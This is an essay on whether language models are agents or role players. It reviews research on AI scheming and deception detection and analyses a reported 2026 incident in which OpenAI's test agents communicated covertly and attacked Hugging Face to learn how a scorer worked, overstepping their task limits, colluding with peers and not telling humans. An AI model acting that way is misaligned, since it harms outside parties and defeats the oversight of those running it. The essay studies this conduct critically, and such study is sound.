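Words such as "persona" and "bad boy" suggest that a model is playing a part. This raises the question of who is playing it, and one answer is that nobody is. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) borrow the phrase "role play machines" for systems that can take on many characters and have none of their own. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. An audience can't tell from his performance what he wants or what he will do after the show.

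Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want, repeats the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1970s. One of those scientists, Herbert Terrace, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

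According to Summerfield and colleagues, studies of scheming rely too much on striking anecdotes and often lack a proper comparison. In one study, researchers looking for models that cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might simply have played badly. In other studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If the model carries on with the task, they may report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that a model would waver in the same way if it were given two conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

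These are good criticisms of particular experiments, and the critics do not claim that scheming is impossible. The comparison with an actor is weaker. Lu and colleagues found that each model has a usual character, with a measurable position, that it keeps to in most everyday work. An actor who has played the same part in nearly every conversation for a year has something close to a character, even if certain questions can make him drop it.

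On the opposing view, a model has beliefs and goals if ascribing them to it predicts its behavior well, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that a user's impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but survives long exchanges with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models often become less accurate in long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not prove that users are talking to an agent.

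Part of the disagreement is about method. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* distinguishes asking whether a system is an agent at all from asking whether a particular piece of behaviour is its action. Philosophers take for granted that adults are agents, as earlier sections did with the professor. To decide whether a machine is an agent, they can look for the kind of inner organisation that known agents have, or they can observe what it does, as a biologist would with a new species. Those who speak of role play tend to rely on inner organisation, while those who credit models with goals tend to rely on behaviour.

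In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind propose a way to make progress without settling what a model is. They begin with a dog that whines at the door as though it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. The owner could find out more by seeing whether the dog stops whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Likewise, researchers can change what a model has reason to believe about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

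Smith and colleagues point out that if a researcher tells a model to play a liar, its false statements may show only that it follows instructions. They add that a prompt may also change what the model treats as true, in which case a false statement could be honest. They think there may sometimes be no fact about what a current model believes or intends. In those cases, neither "it was only playing a role" nor "it meant to deceive" would be true.

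### Why OpenAI's agents joined an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which were language models working on tasks for a long time by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

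The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each target. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible under that rule. The agents had found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail them for it. According to METR, they carried out the attack mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

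The investigators had AI systems classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **To learn about the scorer or gain access to it** | 97 |
| **To find solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **To obtain shared resources or login details** | 66 |
| **To explore because the chance was there** | 44 |
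| **To carry out work another agent had assigned** | 25 |
| **To reset the program it was meant to break into** | 25 |
| **To help other agents** | 21 |

This conduct went against what OpenAI wanted, but it is easy to understand, and it does not look like weakness of will. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but one concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If those words reflect a judgement, the agent acted on it, like a person who breaks a rule because everyone else is doing so.

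Nothing in the table suggests that a villainous persona had taken over. The broken tasks were a fault in the test, and they explain why the agents were looking for a way round the rules, but not why they were willing to attack a company. A disposition is a better explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and an OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Developers usually want persistence and helpfulness to colleagues. The agents may have acted in character in almost everything except ignoring the limits of their task. But the situation did not determine what every agent would do, since at least one called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

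The incident also provides something like the test that Smith and colleagues recommend. OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Someone who knew only the facts would have expected them to do so, while someone who credited them with a false belief about the scorer would have predicted that they would keep looking for a way round it, as they did. The intentional stance therefore predicted their behaviour correctly, though an actor improvising the part of a determined hacker might have done the same. However, the actor comparison was meant to reassure people that a performance has no consequences offstage, and the agents' actions involved a real company, Hugging Face.

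These findings about motives are provisional. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification in the table carefully. A year before the attack, Summerfield and colleagues had warned that the reasoning a model writes down may reflect only part of what produces its behaviour.

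### Who answers for it?

If a toxic persona feature led a model to recommend robbery, the recommendation is attributable to the model in a thin sense, because it came from a disposition that researchers can find and measure. Accountability requires someone who can answer for the act. People in Mayotte could hold the spirit Maimouna to her promise because she remembered it. An agent's run ends when its task does, and a new run of the same model normally remembers nothing. The model could write an apology on request, but, like Anna apologising for the coat, it would know about the act only from the records. Developers already take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards models.

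Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and limits. The term allows that a system can act autonomously without assuming that it is morally responsible. It describes current practice sensibly, but it doesn't prove that a model could never be responsible, and it doesn't settle which of several people should answer for what the system does.

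Responsibility for a model acting out of character depends on how the conduct came about. A user who invents a character to get instructions for a crime is responsible for what he does with them, but a developer who knows that the trick usually works and leaves it available shares the blame. A distressed user whose messages lead a model away from its usual persona has done nothing wrong. Responsibility for that kind of drift lies with those who built the model and offered it to the public, since they can no longer say that it is unforeseeable.

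In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI had told the agents what to do. The company chose the training, set the test and deliberately switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking. Its responsibility, like a dog keeper's, depends largely on what it knew. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. If the people running the test in July knew this, they had a warning, and even if they did not, it is fair to ask whether they should have, since developers can monitor their models far more closely than an owner can watch a dog.

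The agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of all the records found between three and six that did, and none of them went on to tell a human. One reasoned that reporting was not its task.

METR's inquiry did not cover how this behaviour arose in training. According to the news site The Decoder, the organisation wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. It also recommends removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would show which training data had produced the behaviour much more directly than the agents' own words. METR's investigators could not run the main model from July, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access.
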